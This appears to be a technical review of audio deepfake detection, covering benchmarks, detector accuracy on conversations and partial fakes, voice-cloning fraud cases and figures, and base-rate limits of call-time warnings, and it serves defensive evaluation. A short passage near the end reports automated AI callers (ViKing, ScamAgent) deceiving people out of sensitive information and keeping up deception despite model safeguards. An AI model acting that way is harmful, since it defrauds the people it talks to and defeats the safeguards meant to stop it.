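*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) had already shown that detectors' laboratory scores carry over badly to audio in circulation. Its collection contains 56.5 hours of audio that circulated in 2024, in 42 languages. Most came from journalists and other users of TrueMedia.org, a free checking service, who submitted items they couldn't judge themselves, so the collection is harder than a random sample of fakes.

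Three open detectors that had an AUC of about 1.0 on ASVspoof 2019 averaged 0.51 on this audio. The best of eight commercial detectors reached 89% accuracy and an AUC of 0.93. After further training on 60% of the collection, the best open detector reached 86% accuracy on the rest. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the commercial detectors' advantage may come mainly from better training data. Even after this training, the open detectors' accuracy was about 18% lower on clips with background music, which anyone can add to a fake.

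The commercial score is probably slightly too high because the test was more likely to leave out fakes that most commercial detectors missed. When a clip's source didn't establish whether it was real, the researchers labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of synthesis and at least two commercial detectors classified it as fake. The 89% score also dates from December 2024 and should not be taken to represent current products. Neither Speech DF Arena nor Neural Defend's evaluation includes the collection, so their results don't show how much later systems have improved on it.

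### Commercial detectors in late 2026

Error rates on ASVspoof 5 have fallen quickly. When Dowerah and colleagues published their leaderboard in September 2025, Resemble AI's detector had an equal error rate of 16.29% on that set and Whispeak's had 9.92%. By November 2026, the leaderboard showed 0.45% and 0.71% for newer products from the same companies. Neural Defend's detector has an even lower rate, 0.14%. Compression reduces its accuracy only slightly, and its worst result, 0.35%, was for clips that had passed through both MP3 and Encodec. Of the 302 fakes it missed, 146 were made with YourTTS, the hardest type for the 2024 teams.

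Some of this progress may reflect developers' familiarity with the test. The labels for ASVspoof 5 are public, so developers can use them to choose between versions of a product even if they never train on the clips. Neural Defend reports that it made no adjustments for individual benchmarks, but its evaluation doesn't list the model's training data, so outsiders can't tell which of the generators were represented in that data.

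Podonos, which runs a separate leaderboard of commercial services, keeps its labels private. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026), in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, reproduce its results of October 29, 2026, for 28 systems. The test has 4,524 English clips, half of them genuine, with an average length of 4.8 seconds. The fakes come from about 25 generators, including ElevenLabs. A selection of the results:

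| System | Accuracy | Fakes missed | Genuine clips flagged | Clips refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend ARCAS 290M | 99.93% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Resemble DETECT-World | 99.47% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Hiya | 99.14% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| Pindrop | 95.05% | 3.7% | 6.2% | 0% |
| Hive | 83.53% | 30.5% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Reality Defender | 71.27% | 3.6% | 53.7% | 17.2% |
| AASIST trained on ASVspoof 2019 | 48.17% | 51.1% | 52.6% | 0% |

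Thirteen systems scored at least 95%, up from two in May. These figures use each product's own threshold, which is the one a customer would use. Reality Defender's system caught nearly all the fakes but also flagged as fake more than half of the genuine clips it accepted for analysis.

Although the labels are private, the test is not fully independent. Podonos ran only three of the commercial products, including Hive's and Reality Defender's. The other companies ran their own software and submitted the answers. Under the current rules, a company sees its result before deciding whether to publish it, so poor scores may never appear. The genuine clips come from three public collections of read speech. A company could identify them by matching the files, and a detector trained on those collections might recognise them without having learned much about synthetic speech. There is no sign that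 anyone cheated, but keeping the labels private doesn't rule it out. Podonos has also prepared telephone versions of the clips but has not yet published results for them.

Playing a fake through a loudspeaker and re-recording it reduces detection more than compression does. In Neural Defend's test on EchoFake, a dataset that includes fakes from 11 recent voice-cloning systems, ARCAS detected 99.8% of the fakes as original files but only 57.6% after they were replayed and re-recorded. It still accepted more than 99% of genuine recordings treated the same way. This result is more convincing than the company's first-place rankings because a company has little reason to exaggerate a weakness in its own product.

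Very little of this testing uses generators made for conversation. SpeechFake includes ChatTTS, an open-source system for dialogue, and ARCAS detected nearly all of the 12,956 ChatTTS clips. But in Singh and colleagues' test with Dia2, described earlier, success on one generator often didn't carry over to the next. Both tests measure whether a detector recognises a generator's sound, not whether it can use the timing of an exchange.

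### Short clips of one person reading

Most of the speech in these collections is read aloud, because audiobooks and reading tests are easy to obtain in bulk, with transcripts and a known speaker. A generator can then speak the same words as the person, so the wording doesn't reveal which recording is synthetic. Wang and colleagues add that uniform genuine recordings help detectors learn traces of synthesis instead of differences between microphones. They acknowledge that ASVspoof 5 is still limited to "audiobook-style read speech".

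A clip with one speaker needs only one label, but a recording with several speakers may need a label for each stretch of speech. Many detectors also accept only about four seconds of sound, so a benchmark for them does not benefit from longer recordings. Li and colleagues cut longer clips to that length and repeated shorter ones to fill it.

Scores on four-second clips are hard to apply to a whole conversation. An hour of talk contains 900 windows of that length, and a detector with a false alarm rate of 1.45% would flag about 13 of them in a genuine recording. The detector's user then has to choose a threshold for how many flagged windows make a recording suspicious. Deepfake-Eval-2024 contained longer files, but Chandra and colleagues scored the open detectors on separate four-second segments, so their results don't show where to set that threshold.

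The false alarm rate on spontaneous speech is also uncertain. *Teffic-Audio* added about 1.9 million genuine recordings to its training data because earlier research had found that unfamiliar noise, rooms and speaking styles can make detectors flag genuine speech. ARCAS flags 4.3% of the genuine clips in ML-ITW, which come from interviews and speeches, and 0.16% of those in ASVspoof 5. Platform compression and music could explain the difference as easily as speaking style.

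ShiftySpeech makes its fakes by passing real recordings through vocoders. On its podcast clips, the detector ARCAS wrongly flagged 0.13% of the real ones and caught 99.7% of the fakes. On its YouTube clips, it wrongly flagged 4.1% and caught 93.6%. Informal speech apparently need not cause many false alarms when the recording is clean. But a vocoder copy keeps the original speaker's words, hesitations and timing, so the test doesn't show how well ARCAS would detect conversations in which a machine had generated those too.

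## Detecting fakes in recordings with several speakers

A detector that gives a recording one score can't show which speaker or which sentence is synthetic. That hardly matters for a clip of one person reading, but in a conversation the synthetic part may be every voice, one voice or three seconds of a long call. The smaller that part is, the less it affects the score.

Ahmed, Janeja and Purushotham (2026), in *Multi-Speaker Conversational Audio Deepfake*, prompted by a faked conversation that circulated before Slovakia's 2023 election, classify such recordings by setting, number of speakers and extent of the manipulation. The extent matters most for detection:

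| What is synthetic | Example |
|---|---|
| Every speaker | a generated podcast |
| Parts of several speakers' speech | an interview with a new question and a new answer spliced in |
| Some or all of one speaker's speech | a recorded meeting with one altered sentence, or a voice agent phoning a customer |

A *partial fake* is a genuine recording in which only some words, sentences or speakers are synthetic. Even attentive listeners catch fewer of these fakes, according to research cited by Erscoi and Kinnunen.

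The line between altered and unaltered speech isn't always clear. *Partially Edited Audio* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) points out that many editing programs pass the whole recording through a neural codec, which leaves traces even in words nobody changed. A court that needs the original signal may want a detector to flag those words, but a newspaper checking a quotation may not.

### A three-second insertion in a 60-second call

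Suppose a detector scores a 60-second call in two-second windows that start one second apart, the arrangement used by Roy (2026), in *Zero-Shot Temporal Localisation of Audio Deepfakes in Multi-Speaker Conversations*. The windows start at 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 58 seconds, which makes 59. A fraudster has replaced the speech between 30 and 33 seconds with a clone reading out a different account number. Four windows contain some of the clone, those starting at 29, 30, 31 and 32 seconds. If these score 0.95 and all the others 0.05, the average is

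(4 × 0.95 + 55 × 0.05) / 59 ≈ 0.11

At a threshold of 0.5, the detector labels the call "real", even though it gave the clone a very high score. The average score would pass 0.5 only if at least 30 of the windows contained synthetic speech, which would require replacing about 29 seconds of the call. Roy found that scoring whole files worked little better than chance on conversations that mix genuine and synthetic speech, with an equal error rate of about 44%.

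Using the highest window score instead of the average would catch the clone, but a false alarm in one window would then be enough to flag a genuine call. If each of a genuine call's 59 windows had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the detector would flag 1 − 0.99⁵⁹, or about 45%, of genuine calls. False alarms tend to occur together in overlapping windows, so the real share would be lower, but still well above 1%.

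*Localisation* systems find where the synthetic speech is in a recording by labelling each stretch separately. Their equal error rates are usually calculated over short stretches, so they can't be compared directly with rates calculated over whole files.

### Overlap, speaker changes and background sound

When a real and a synthetic voice overlap, the real one may mask traces of synthesis in the other. Software can try to separate the voices before checking them. But separation models struggle with real recordings because developers train them on simulated mixtures with a fixed number of speakers, as *Online speaker diarization of meetings guided by speech separation* (2024) explains.

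Separation also changes the audio that the detector analyzes. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MixedTruth*, studied speech mixed with background sound, such as traffic or café chatter. They argue that separating the two before detection passes the separator's errors to the detector and often amplifies them. Their detector, TruMix, uses the separated signals mainly to select which parts of the original mixture to focus on. It sorts recordings into eight categories, such as real speech over a synthetic background, and its AUC averaged 0.985 on the researchers' own collection. But TruMix treats all the speech in a recording as one component, so it can't report that only one of two speakers is synthetic.

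Speaker changes have less predictable effects. *LENS-DF* (Liu, Ge and colleagues, 2025) made long recordings by joining ten clips from ASVspoof 2019, many with added background noise. The recordings usually lasted 15 to 50 seconds, and seven of the ten clips in each fake were synthetic. A detector trained on the original short, clean clips had an equal error rate of 0.15% on similar clips and 2.9% on the long recordings. The loss of accuracy was modest, probably because most of each fake was synthetic, unlike the call with a three-second insertion.

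Liu and colleagues then compared long recordings of one speaker with long recordings of several:

| Training recordings | Whole-file error, one speaker | Whole-file error, several speakers | Localisation error, one speaker | Localisation error, several speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One speaker | 7.9% | 1.3% | 16.1% | 19.6% |
| Several speakers | 11.1% | 0.6% | 17.4% | 13.7% |

Both detectors classified whole recordings more accurately when several people spoke. Speaker changes made it harder for the detector trained on one speaker at a time to locate the fake parts, but training on several speakers removed that disadvantage. Liu and colleagues suspect that the detectors rely partly on who is speaking instead of on traces of synthesis, but they didn't test this directly.

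Other evidence also suggests that speaker identity can mislead a detector. In *Assessing the Impact of Speaker Identity in Speech Spoofing Detection*, Dao, Matrouf and Evans (2026) trained a detector to discard information about the speaker, which lowered its average equal error rate on four datasets by 17% relative to the ordinary version.

Background noise raises error rates more than speaker changes do. The best localiser in the LENS-DF tests had an error rate of about 5% without noise and 13.7% on the usual noisy recordings. In *SPADE*, Tseng, Fursule and colleagues (2026) trained localisers on clean English recordings containing edits made with one of several speech generators. For edits made with XTTS, the error rate rose from 0.3% in clean sound to 10.4% when the noise had a tenth of the speech's power, and to 21.7% when the two had equal power. For edits made with another generator,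 VoiceCraft-X, it rose from 0.7% to 27.9% with the weaker noise and to 29.3% with simulated room echo.

Removing all sound above 4,000 hertz, roughly what an ordinary telephone line does, raised the two error rates only to 2.3% and 0.8%. A phone line's limited bandwidth may therefore be a smaller problem than the caller's room. This test didn't include telephone codecs, which can do additional damage.

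Whether a detector was trained on a generator's speech can affect its error rate more than the background does. Ge, Wang and Yamagishi (2026), in *What Do Deepfake Audio Detectors Hear?*, trained four detectors on speech mixed with other sounds. When the background was genuine, the equal error rates were 3–10% for fake speech from two sources represented in the training data, but 37–50% for speech from SoulX-Podcast, a podcast-style generator absent from that data. When the background was also synthetic, the error rates for SoulX-Podcast fell to 16–20%, presumably because the detectors picked up the fake background.

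### MsCADD and wholly synthetic conversations

In MsCADD, the collection that Ahmed and colleagues built, every speaker in a fake conversation is synthetic. It has 2,830 two-speaker clips of 10 to 22 seconds. The 1,148 genuine clips come from a collection of YouTube conversations, which also supplied scripts for the synthetic ones. VITS, a text-to-speech system, generated 573 of the synthetic clips one turn at a time, and NotebookLM generated the other 1,109. The researchers kept 20% of the clips for testing and reported results for three detectors. The d-primes below are calculated from the two rates.

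| Detector | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d-prime | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFCC-LCNN | 92.8% | 46.6% | 1.5 | 62% |
| RawNet2 | 84.3% | 2.6% | 2.9 | 90% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 82.5% | 2.2% | 2.9 | 89% |

The figures for LFCC-LCNN don't agree with one another. About 59% of the clips are synthetic, and the test portion kept that proportion, so the two rates imply an accuracy of

0.59 × 92.8% + 0.41 × 53.4% ≈ 77%

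instead of 62%. At least one of the published numbers must be wrong, although LFCC-LCNN comes last on either version. The other two detectors missed about one fake in six and seldom flagged genuine conversations.

Those results probably overstate the detectors' accuracy. The collection has only seven synthetic voices, and NotebookLM's two hosts account for 66% of the fakes. A detector that had learned to recognise only these two voices would have a hit rate of about 66%. In the VITS conversations, the gaps between turns are all about half a second, longer and far more regular than in ordinary talk. All the genuine clips come from YouTube, so traces of its compression could also help a detector distinguish them from the fakes.

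The training and test portions also contain fakes from the same two generators, so the results don't show how a detector trained on MsCADD would do with a new generator. The wav2vec 2.0 detector is partly an exception, because Ahmed and colleagues used a public version already trained to detect deepfakes. Its hit rate of 82.5% is therefore the most useful of the three as a guide to unfamiliar conversations, although its earlier training may have included speech from VITS. The researchers didn't calculate separate results for VITS and NotebookLM, which would show whether dialogue generated by a newer product is harder to catch than joined clips.

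### One synthetic speaker in a live call

If one party to a call is synthetic throughout, a detector can analyze that party's speech alone, provided the two voices can be separated. Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026), in *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*, recorded 200 video calls, 37 hours in total, between a person and an AI agent with a synthetic face and voice. They separated the speakers by tracking lip movements and using *diarization*, software that works out who spoke when. An ordinary phone call has no video for lip tracking, but the other party's voice often arrives on its own channel.

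Even with the speakers separated, the four audio detectors did poorly. The best, DF-Arena-1B, had an equal error rate of 23% for agents from one supplier and 26% for those from another. At its built-in threshold, its accuracy was 60% for the first supplier and 49% for the second, where guessing would give 50%. Two of the other detectors had an accuracy of exactly 50% for both suppliers, as a detector would if it gave every clip the same label. One text detector, working from transcripts, did better than any of the audio detectors, with an equal error rate of 8% for the first supplier's agents and 23% for the second's. Transcripts may therefore help identify agents that audio detectors miss.

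The participants were not warned that they would be talking to an AI. Afterwards, 80.5% said they had realised within ten seconds, and only 1% said they never had. They could tell from the question that the other party was an agent, which may have encouraged some to claim they had noticed early. They could also see the agent's face, and unnatural movement was the clue they mentioned most often, just ahead of the tone and pattern of the voice. The result is therefore weak evidence of how quickly people would recognise the same voices as AI by telephone.

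The audio detectors did not use timing, which was a strong clue. The agents took 3.79 seconds on average to reply, while people typically take about a quarter of a second. The agents also said 46% more words than the participants in about the same speaking time. A program that measured delays and speaking rates might have caught many of these agents, but it would soon be outdated, since live systems released later in 2026 reply in about half a second. Ahmed and colleagues list turn-taking, interruptions and pauses among the cues they plan to use in future detectors.

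### Finding replaced words and sentences

Research on partial fakes began with recordings of one speaker. *An Initial Investigation for Detecting Partially Spoofed Audio* (2021) introduced PartialSpoof, a collection of genuine recordings with short synthetic segments inserted. Detectors trained on wholly synthetic clips did much worse on these, while detectors trained on partial fakes could detect both kinds. Finding the inserted segments was considerably harder than deciding whether a clip contained any.

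*The PartialSpoof Database and Countermeasures for the Detection of Short Fake Speech* (2022) describes fakes made by pairing each genuine sentence with a synthetic one and swapping short segments at random. This produces many clips with different proportions of synthetic speech, and the database includes labels for each segment. Random swaps seldom change a sentence's meaning in the way a fraudster would, but they are a demanding test because most of the segments last less than a second.

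A window of audio that contains both genuine and synthetic speech has no single correct label. *Split and Conquer Partial Deepfake Speech* (Rimon, Gal and Permuter, 2026) avoids this problem by splitting the recording before classifying it. One network estimates, every 20 milliseconds, whether the recording switches between genuine and synthetic speech. The software cuts the recording wherever it detects a switch, and a second network classifies each piece as genuine or synthetic. The software extends short pieces to give the second network enough audio, repeating them alternately backwards and forwards to avoid an abrupt jump at each repeat.

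On PartialSpoof, the combined system had an equal error rate of 6.55% for individual 20-millisecond frames, compared with 7.61% for the best earlier method in the comparison. When Rimon and colleagues supplied the true cutting points, the error rate fell to 2.78%, so misplaced cuts caused more than half of the errors. The error rate for deciding whether a whole clip contained synthetic speech was 0.58%. On Half-Truth, a Mandarin collection with longer synthetic segments, the error rate for individual frames was 0.01%.

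The PartialSpoof results come from a system trained on other clips from the same collection, and other localisers have done far worse on recordings from a different collection. Tseng and colleagues tested a PartialSpoof-trained localiser on English recordings edited with five newer generators. Its error rate was 46% on average and 52% on F5-TTS. Training on all five generators reduced the average to 7.7%. When they left one generator out of training, the error rate on it ranged from 14.7% for XTTS to 37.7% for F5-TTS.

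The training language mattered less. A localiser trained only on English edits made with XTTS had an average error rate of 2.3% across 12 languages. *Alethia* (2026) also found that models trained on PartialSpoof or Half-Truth performed almost at chance on other datasets, while its own model, trained on a large set of fakes, generalised much better.

One reason for these failures is that detectors rely heavily on the joins between genuine and synthetic speech, as Zhang and colleagues conclude from earlier analyses. PartialSpoof's joins are fairly crude, whereas newer editing software generates replacement words to fit the sound on either side. Long replacements can also cause errors. A localiser that Tseng and colleagues trained on English recordings with several short edits had an error rate of 5.9% on similar Spanish recordings, but 27.5% when each recording had one longer edit. In a conversation,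 a forger could replace a whole turn and place both joins in the silences between speakers.

If a conversation contains several synthetic passages, an investigator may want to know whether the same software made them. *Spoof Diarization* (2024) proposes grouping synthetic segments by the method that made them, as ordinary diarization groups speech by speaker. This grouping could help trace a fake's origin in court, but Zhang and colleagues say the approach remains little explored for long recordings with several speakers.

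### Locating inserted speech in meetings

Roy tried to locate synthetic speech in conversations without training a new detector. The method takes the scores that an existing detector gives to two-second windows, smooths them and converts them into time intervals. It starts marking speech as synthetic when the smoothed score reaches 0.55 and stops only when it drops below 0.35. Using two thresholds keeps small fluctuations in the score from splitting an interval. The method then discards any interval shorter than two seconds.

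The main test used 180 constructed conversations of about 60 seconds, 126 of them for testing and the rest for setting thresholds. Each joined four clips of 12 to 18 seconds by different speakers from ASVspoof 5, with one of seven types of compression. Some conversations were wholly genuine, some wholly synthetic and the others half and half. Roy measured how well the marked intervals matched the true ones as

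overlap = seconds both marked and synthetic / seconds either marked or synthetic

If the synthetic speech runs from 30 to 33 seconds and the system marks 29 to 34, the overlap is 3/5, or 0.6. The average overlap was 0.90 with DF-Arena-1B, 0.64 with a wav2vec 2.0 detector and 0.49 with AASIST. AASIST marked nearly all of the audio as synthetic, and about half of it was, so its score shows almost no ability to locate fakes. Even with DF-Arena-1B, the edges of correctly matched intervals were off by 3.5 seconds on average, which is tolerable for a 15-second turn but longer than the insertion in the 60-second call.

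Roy then used excerpts from the AMI corpus, a collection of recorded meetings with natural turn-taking and overlapping speech. In 40 of them, Roy replaced part of a speaker's turn with about three seconds of speech cloned from the same speaker using F5-TTS. Another 40 were unedited. Roy excluded the detector AASIST because it marked most of the genuine speech in them as synthetic.

| Detector | Synthetic seconds found | Edited excerpts missed entirely | Genuine seconds flagged, unedited excerpts | Genuine seconds flagged, edited excerpts |
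|---|---|---|---|---|
| DF-Arena-1B | 9% | 35 of 40 | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 21% | 31 of 40 | 0.4% | 12.6% |

The low false alarm rates on unedited meetings are encouraging, because overlap and quick speaker changes evidently don't make these detectors flag much genuine speech. But the detectors found few of the clones. Roy attributes the misses to the generator, F5-TTS, which was absent from the detectors' training data. That is plausible, because Tseng and colleagues measured high error rates for the same generator. But the inserted speech was also much shorter than in the constructed conversations, so the test can't separate the effect of the generator from the effect of length.

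The wav2vec 2.0 detector found a higher share of the synthetic seconds, but it also flagged 12.6% of the genuine speech in the edited excerpts. That is about seven seconds per excerpt, more than twice the length of the clone. Its average overlap with the inserted speech was only 0.04. This is a small study by a single author, with 40 excerpts of each kind and one cloning system, so the percentages could change considerably in a larger test.

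## Fraud by telephone and online call

In a fraudulent phone call, everything the victim hears from the caller can be synthetic, so the fraudster doesn't need to hide a few cloned words in a genuine recording. Official statistics show billions of dollars lost to impersonators, but they seldom include whether the voice was synthetic. Software can warn people during a call, but calls with cloned voices are probably rare, and if so, most warnings will be false even with a good detector. People can also check a caller's identity by calling back on a known number, which doesn't depend on how convincing the voice is.

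### Common schemes

In a family emergency call, someone who sounds like a relative claims to be in jail, in hospital or kidnapped, and to need money at once. In executive impersonation, someone pretending to be a chief executive asks an employee for an urgent, confidential payment. Other callers pose as bank staff, tax officials or police. For example, *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice* (Cole, October 2026) reported the imitation of a particular sheriff.

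A person can make any of these calls by speaking through voice conversion software or playing prepared clips. A speech-to-speech system can also hold the conversation on its own, so one fraudster can run many calls at once. Many of these frauds don't require a cloned voice, because few people know what their bank's security staff sound like.

### Cases from 2026

On November 5, 2026, prosecutors in New York announced charges against three men accused of taking about $129 million from companies. ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) describes the alleged method. An employee, often in the accounting department, received an email that appeared to come from the chief executive and asked for help with a confidential transaction. In a phone or video call, the men used AI to imitate the executive's voice and sometimes face. They then referred the employee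 to a lawyer, whom one of them also impersonated, for instructions to wire the money abroad. The victims included hospital systems in Missouri and California and a bank in Rhode Island.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) calls the technology "super intelligence", an unusual term. The announcement names no tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026), and the charges are unproven. Even if they are proven, the $129 million doesn't measure what a cloned voice can achieve alone, because the emails and the false lawyer also helped persuade the victims. One of the accused had a handwritten script headed "Lawyer Call", so a person apparently did some of the talking.

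The evidence of cloning is often weaker in family cases. Hot 101.9's *AI Voice Scam Cons California Mom in Five-Hour Kidnapping Hoax* (2026) reports that a mother lost $5,400 to scammers who had cloned her daughter's voice. But a frightened parent recognizing a voice doesn't prove that it was cloned. In the test by Barrington and colleagues, the median listener judged 11% of pairs of different people with similar voices to be the same person. Those listeners didn't know the speakers, but a parent who hears a few seconds of crying could also mistake a human accomplice for their child.

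If police seize a suspect's computer and find cloning software and voice samples on it, these would be much stronger evidence than a victim's memory of the call. In September, Greek police announced that they had broken up a group that cloned the voices of victims' relatives and took more than €1 million. Enikos' *To ελληνικό FBI «ξεσκέπασε» AI απάτη-«μαμούθ»* (2026) reports two arrests.

TechRadar's *'It 100% sounded just like her'* quotes a social media user who got a call from someone who sounded like their wife and asked for a credit card number to pay for gas. The user wasn't fooled, because their wife was at home and drove an electric car. The voice had a "weird cadence", but the replies seemed too fast for AI, so the user suspected a voice filter. There was no recording to check, and fast replies no longer rule out a speech-to-speech system, since some now respond in about half a second.

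### Official figures for 2025

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers complaints to the bureau's internet crime center. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) collects consumer fraud reports. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) covers cases in which customers of its member banks and payment firms lost money.

| Category | Complaints or cases | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| FBI, all complaints | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion |
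| FBI, complaints that mention AI | 22,364 | $893 million |
| FBI, business email compromise that mentions AI | 135 | $30 million |
| FTC, imposter scams | over 1 million | $3.5 billion |
| UK Finance, impersonation of police or bank staff | 6,016 | £55.5 million |
| UK Finance, impersonation of a chief executive | 197 | £5.6 million |

Business email compromise means using hacked or imitated business accounts to redirect payments, sometimes with a supporting phone call. The American totals can't be added together, because the FTC's database includes reports from other government agencies. They are also too low, because reported losses are only a fraction of actual ones, according to an FTC official cited in The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*.

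None of these rows measures the use of synthetic voices. The FBI labels a complaint as AI-related if it contains any reference to AI. The label would therefore include complaints about bogus "AI trading" schemes but miss those from victims who never suspected that a voice was cloned. Investment scams account for 71% of the AI-related losses. The FBI did not use the label in 2023 or 2024, so there is no trend to compare with improvements in voice cloning.

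The bureau also reports losses of more than $5 million to distress scams, its term for calls from a supposed relative in trouble. The figure appears in a passage about voice cloning, but the bureau doesn't say whether the total includes all distress scams or only those that victims linked to AI.

Investment scams cost victims more than $8 billion, including $632 million in complaints that mentioned AI. The FBI regards this gap as showing that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved, but the gap would also exist if most of these scams used no AI. The New York case is better evidence of an undercount. Its alleged $129 million is more than four times the AI-related losses to business email compromise for all of 2025. However, the scheme lasted over a year and a half and had victims in several countries, so the two amounts aren't directly comparable.

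The FTC's imposter category covers texts, emails and social media as well as calls. Reports of government imposters rose by 40% in 2025, according to the FTC (2026), partly because of text messages about unpaid road tolls.

In Britain, the frauds that most resemble voice impersonation have become less common. UK Finance counted 29,406 cases of police or bank impersonation in 2021 and 6,016 in 2025, a fall of 80%. Losses from these cases fell by 60%, so the average loss per case rose. Losses to chief executive fraud halved in 2025. Cheap voice cloning evidently didn't cause a general rise in these frauds, although it may have made individual attempts more successful. UK Finance has no separate category for calls that imitate a relative's voice, so these could have increased without appearing in its figures.

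Calls and texts are still an important route for fraud. Telecommunications enabled 17% of the British cases in which victims authorised a payment themselves, and those cases accounted for 28% of the losses.

### Why victims do worse than test listeners

Listeners in most experiments know that some of the voices are fake, so they can be suspicious with little consequence. Those tested by Barrington and colleagues judged 60.8% of clones to be synthetic, but also 32.6% of genuine clips. Being that suspicious on the telephone would be impractical, because it would mean doubting about a third of genuine callers.

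Suppose a person with the same ability, a d-prime of 0.73, doubts only 1 genuine caller in 100. The formula for d-prime then gives

z(hit rate) = 0.73 + z(1%) = 0.73 − 2.33 = −1.60

which corresponds to a hit rate of about 5.5%. This person hears the difference as well as the listeners in the laboratory, but demands much stronger evidence before suspecting anyone. The equal-width assumption behind d-prime is least reliable at such extreme rates. A longer conversation or a familiar voice could also help.

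A telephone line may also make synthetic speech harder to detect, because its limited bandwidth can remove some traces of synthesis and a caller can blame any odd sound on a bad connection.

Fraudsters add urgency. Bhatti and colleagues cite research showing that people under time pressure rely on quick rules of thumb instead of checking, and note that a live call leaves little time to reflect. Some of the scam clips in their listening study had an urgent tone, but the listeners had no money or relative at stake. In *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026), a marketing professor who studies voice and persuasion says that a familiar voice also lowers people's defences.

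Noticing something wrong may not be enough to protect people from fraud. According to Bhatti and colleagues, an earlier study of telephone scams by Tu and colleagues found that people often complied despite expressing suspicion. A test that scores only whether listeners say "synthetic" would count those people as protected.

### Experiments with automated callers

Software can already carry out the whole conversation. Figueiredo and colleagues ran controlled experiments with ViKing, a system that combines a language model, a synthetic voice and a telephone connection. Bhatti and colleagues report that it obtained sensitive information from participants at "substantial rates". They also cite Badhe's ScamAgent, a system that could keep up a deceptive conversation over many turns despite the language model's safeguards.

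These experiments mainly measured whether the attack succeeded, whether it got past safeguards and how much it cost. They didn't examine how people judged whether the voice was real, so they can't show how much a convincing voice contributed to the attack's success. To find out, researchers would need to compare the automated caller with a person following the same script.

A customer who realises that a caller is automated may still believe the message, because banks and delivery companies use automated voices too. In the spoken Turing test by Li and colleagues, listeners judged live systems to be human less than a third of the time, but that is weak evidence of whether they would have obeyed a request from the same voice. A fraudster will ignore any rule requiring automated callers to identify themselves.

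### Why most alarms would be false

Detectors face a different problem, which is that they must check a very large number of genuine calls to find a few clones. No official figure shows how common cloned calls are. Suppose that 1 call in 10,000 is a clone, and that a detector catches 95% of clones and wrongly flags 5% of genuine calls. A million calls would then include 100 clones and 999,900 genuine calls, and the detector would raise

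100 × 95% = 95 correct alarms

999,900 × 5% ≈ 49,995 false alarms

Only 95 of about 50,090 alarms would be correct, or roughly 1 in 500. If the detector flagged 0.1% of genuine calls instead, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms, and roughly 1 alarm in 11 would be correct.

In general, if p is the share of calls that are clones,

share of alarms that are correct = p × hit rate / [p × hit rate + (1 − p) × false alarm rate]

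Because p is so small, the false alarm rate matters far more than the hit rate. Catching every clone instead of 95% would hardly change the result. For half of all alarms to be correct, the detector could flag only about 1 genuine call in 10,500.

If one call in 10,000 is cloned, someone who gets five calls a day would receive a cloned call about once every five and a half years. A detector with a 5% false alarm rate would give them about 91 false warnings a year, and one with a 0.1% rate would give them about two. At the 5% rate, they would probably switch the detector off long before it caught a cloned call. Bhatti and colleagues cite design studies with older adults in which warning fatigue was already a concern.

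A larger share of alarms would be correct if the detector checked only risky calls. If a bank ran it only when a caller asked to move money to a new account, perhaps 1 call in 100 would use a cloned voice. About 1 alarm in 6 would then be correct at the 5% false alarm rate, and about 9 in 10 at the 0.1% rate.

### Detection during a call

A detector can't give a warning until it has received enough of the caller's speech. Many designs analyze about four seconds at a time, and a caller who gives only short answers such as "yes" and "please hurry" takes longer to supply that much. The delay would hardly matter in a five-hour kidnapping hoax, but a caller asking for a card number could get it within a minute.

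Scoring a call in many windows also adds false alarms, as in the 60-second call described earlier. Requiring two suspicious windows in a row would remove most of them, but the detector would then need at least eight seconds of speech before it could warn anyone.

The October 2026 Podonos test included Hiya, which supplies call screening to mobile carriers, and Pindrop, which sells fraud detection to banks' call centers. The table combines their error rates, and those of other detectors described earlier, with the assumption that 1 call in 10,000 uses a cloned voice. For XLS-R with AASIST and for DF-Arena-1B, it uses the threshold at which the detector misses clones and flags real speech at equal rates.

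| Detector | Test audio | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | clean read speech | 100% | 0.1% | about 1 in 11 |
| Hiya | clean read speech | 98.8% | 0.5% | about 1 in 50 |
| XLS-R with AASIST | 2021 telephone test | 99.2% | 0.8% | about 1 in 85 |
| Neural Defend | social media clips | 78.8% | 4.3% | about 1 in 550 |
| Pindrop | clean read speech | 96.3% | 6.2% | about 1 in 650 |
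| DF-Arena-1B | video calls with AI agents | 77% | 23% | about 1 in 3,000 |

The top two results are probably too optimistic for telephone use, because they come from short, clean recordings of people reading. The telephone test used older generators. The video calls most closely resemble live fraud, and they produced by far the worst result. The agents' suppliers were new to that detector, so a frequently updated product might do better.

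Some systems look for other signs of fraud rather than judging the voice. Google's Scam Detection, on Pixel phones, looks for conversation patterns typical of fraud, so it can also catch human scammers. In Britain, the Scams Signal project gives banks real-time information from mobile networks. UK Finance offers it as an example of useful data sharing but doesn't report how much fraud it prevents.

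Banks also use voice biometrics, which check whether a caller sounds like the account holder. UK Finance calls this software effective and reports that losses to telephone banking fraud fell by 53% in 2025, to £7.9 million, the lowest on record. It says declining use of telephone banking also contributed. A good voice clone is designed to pass this check, so a bank that relies on voice biometrics also needs a detector for synthetic speech or another proof of identity.

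### Checks that don't depend on the voice

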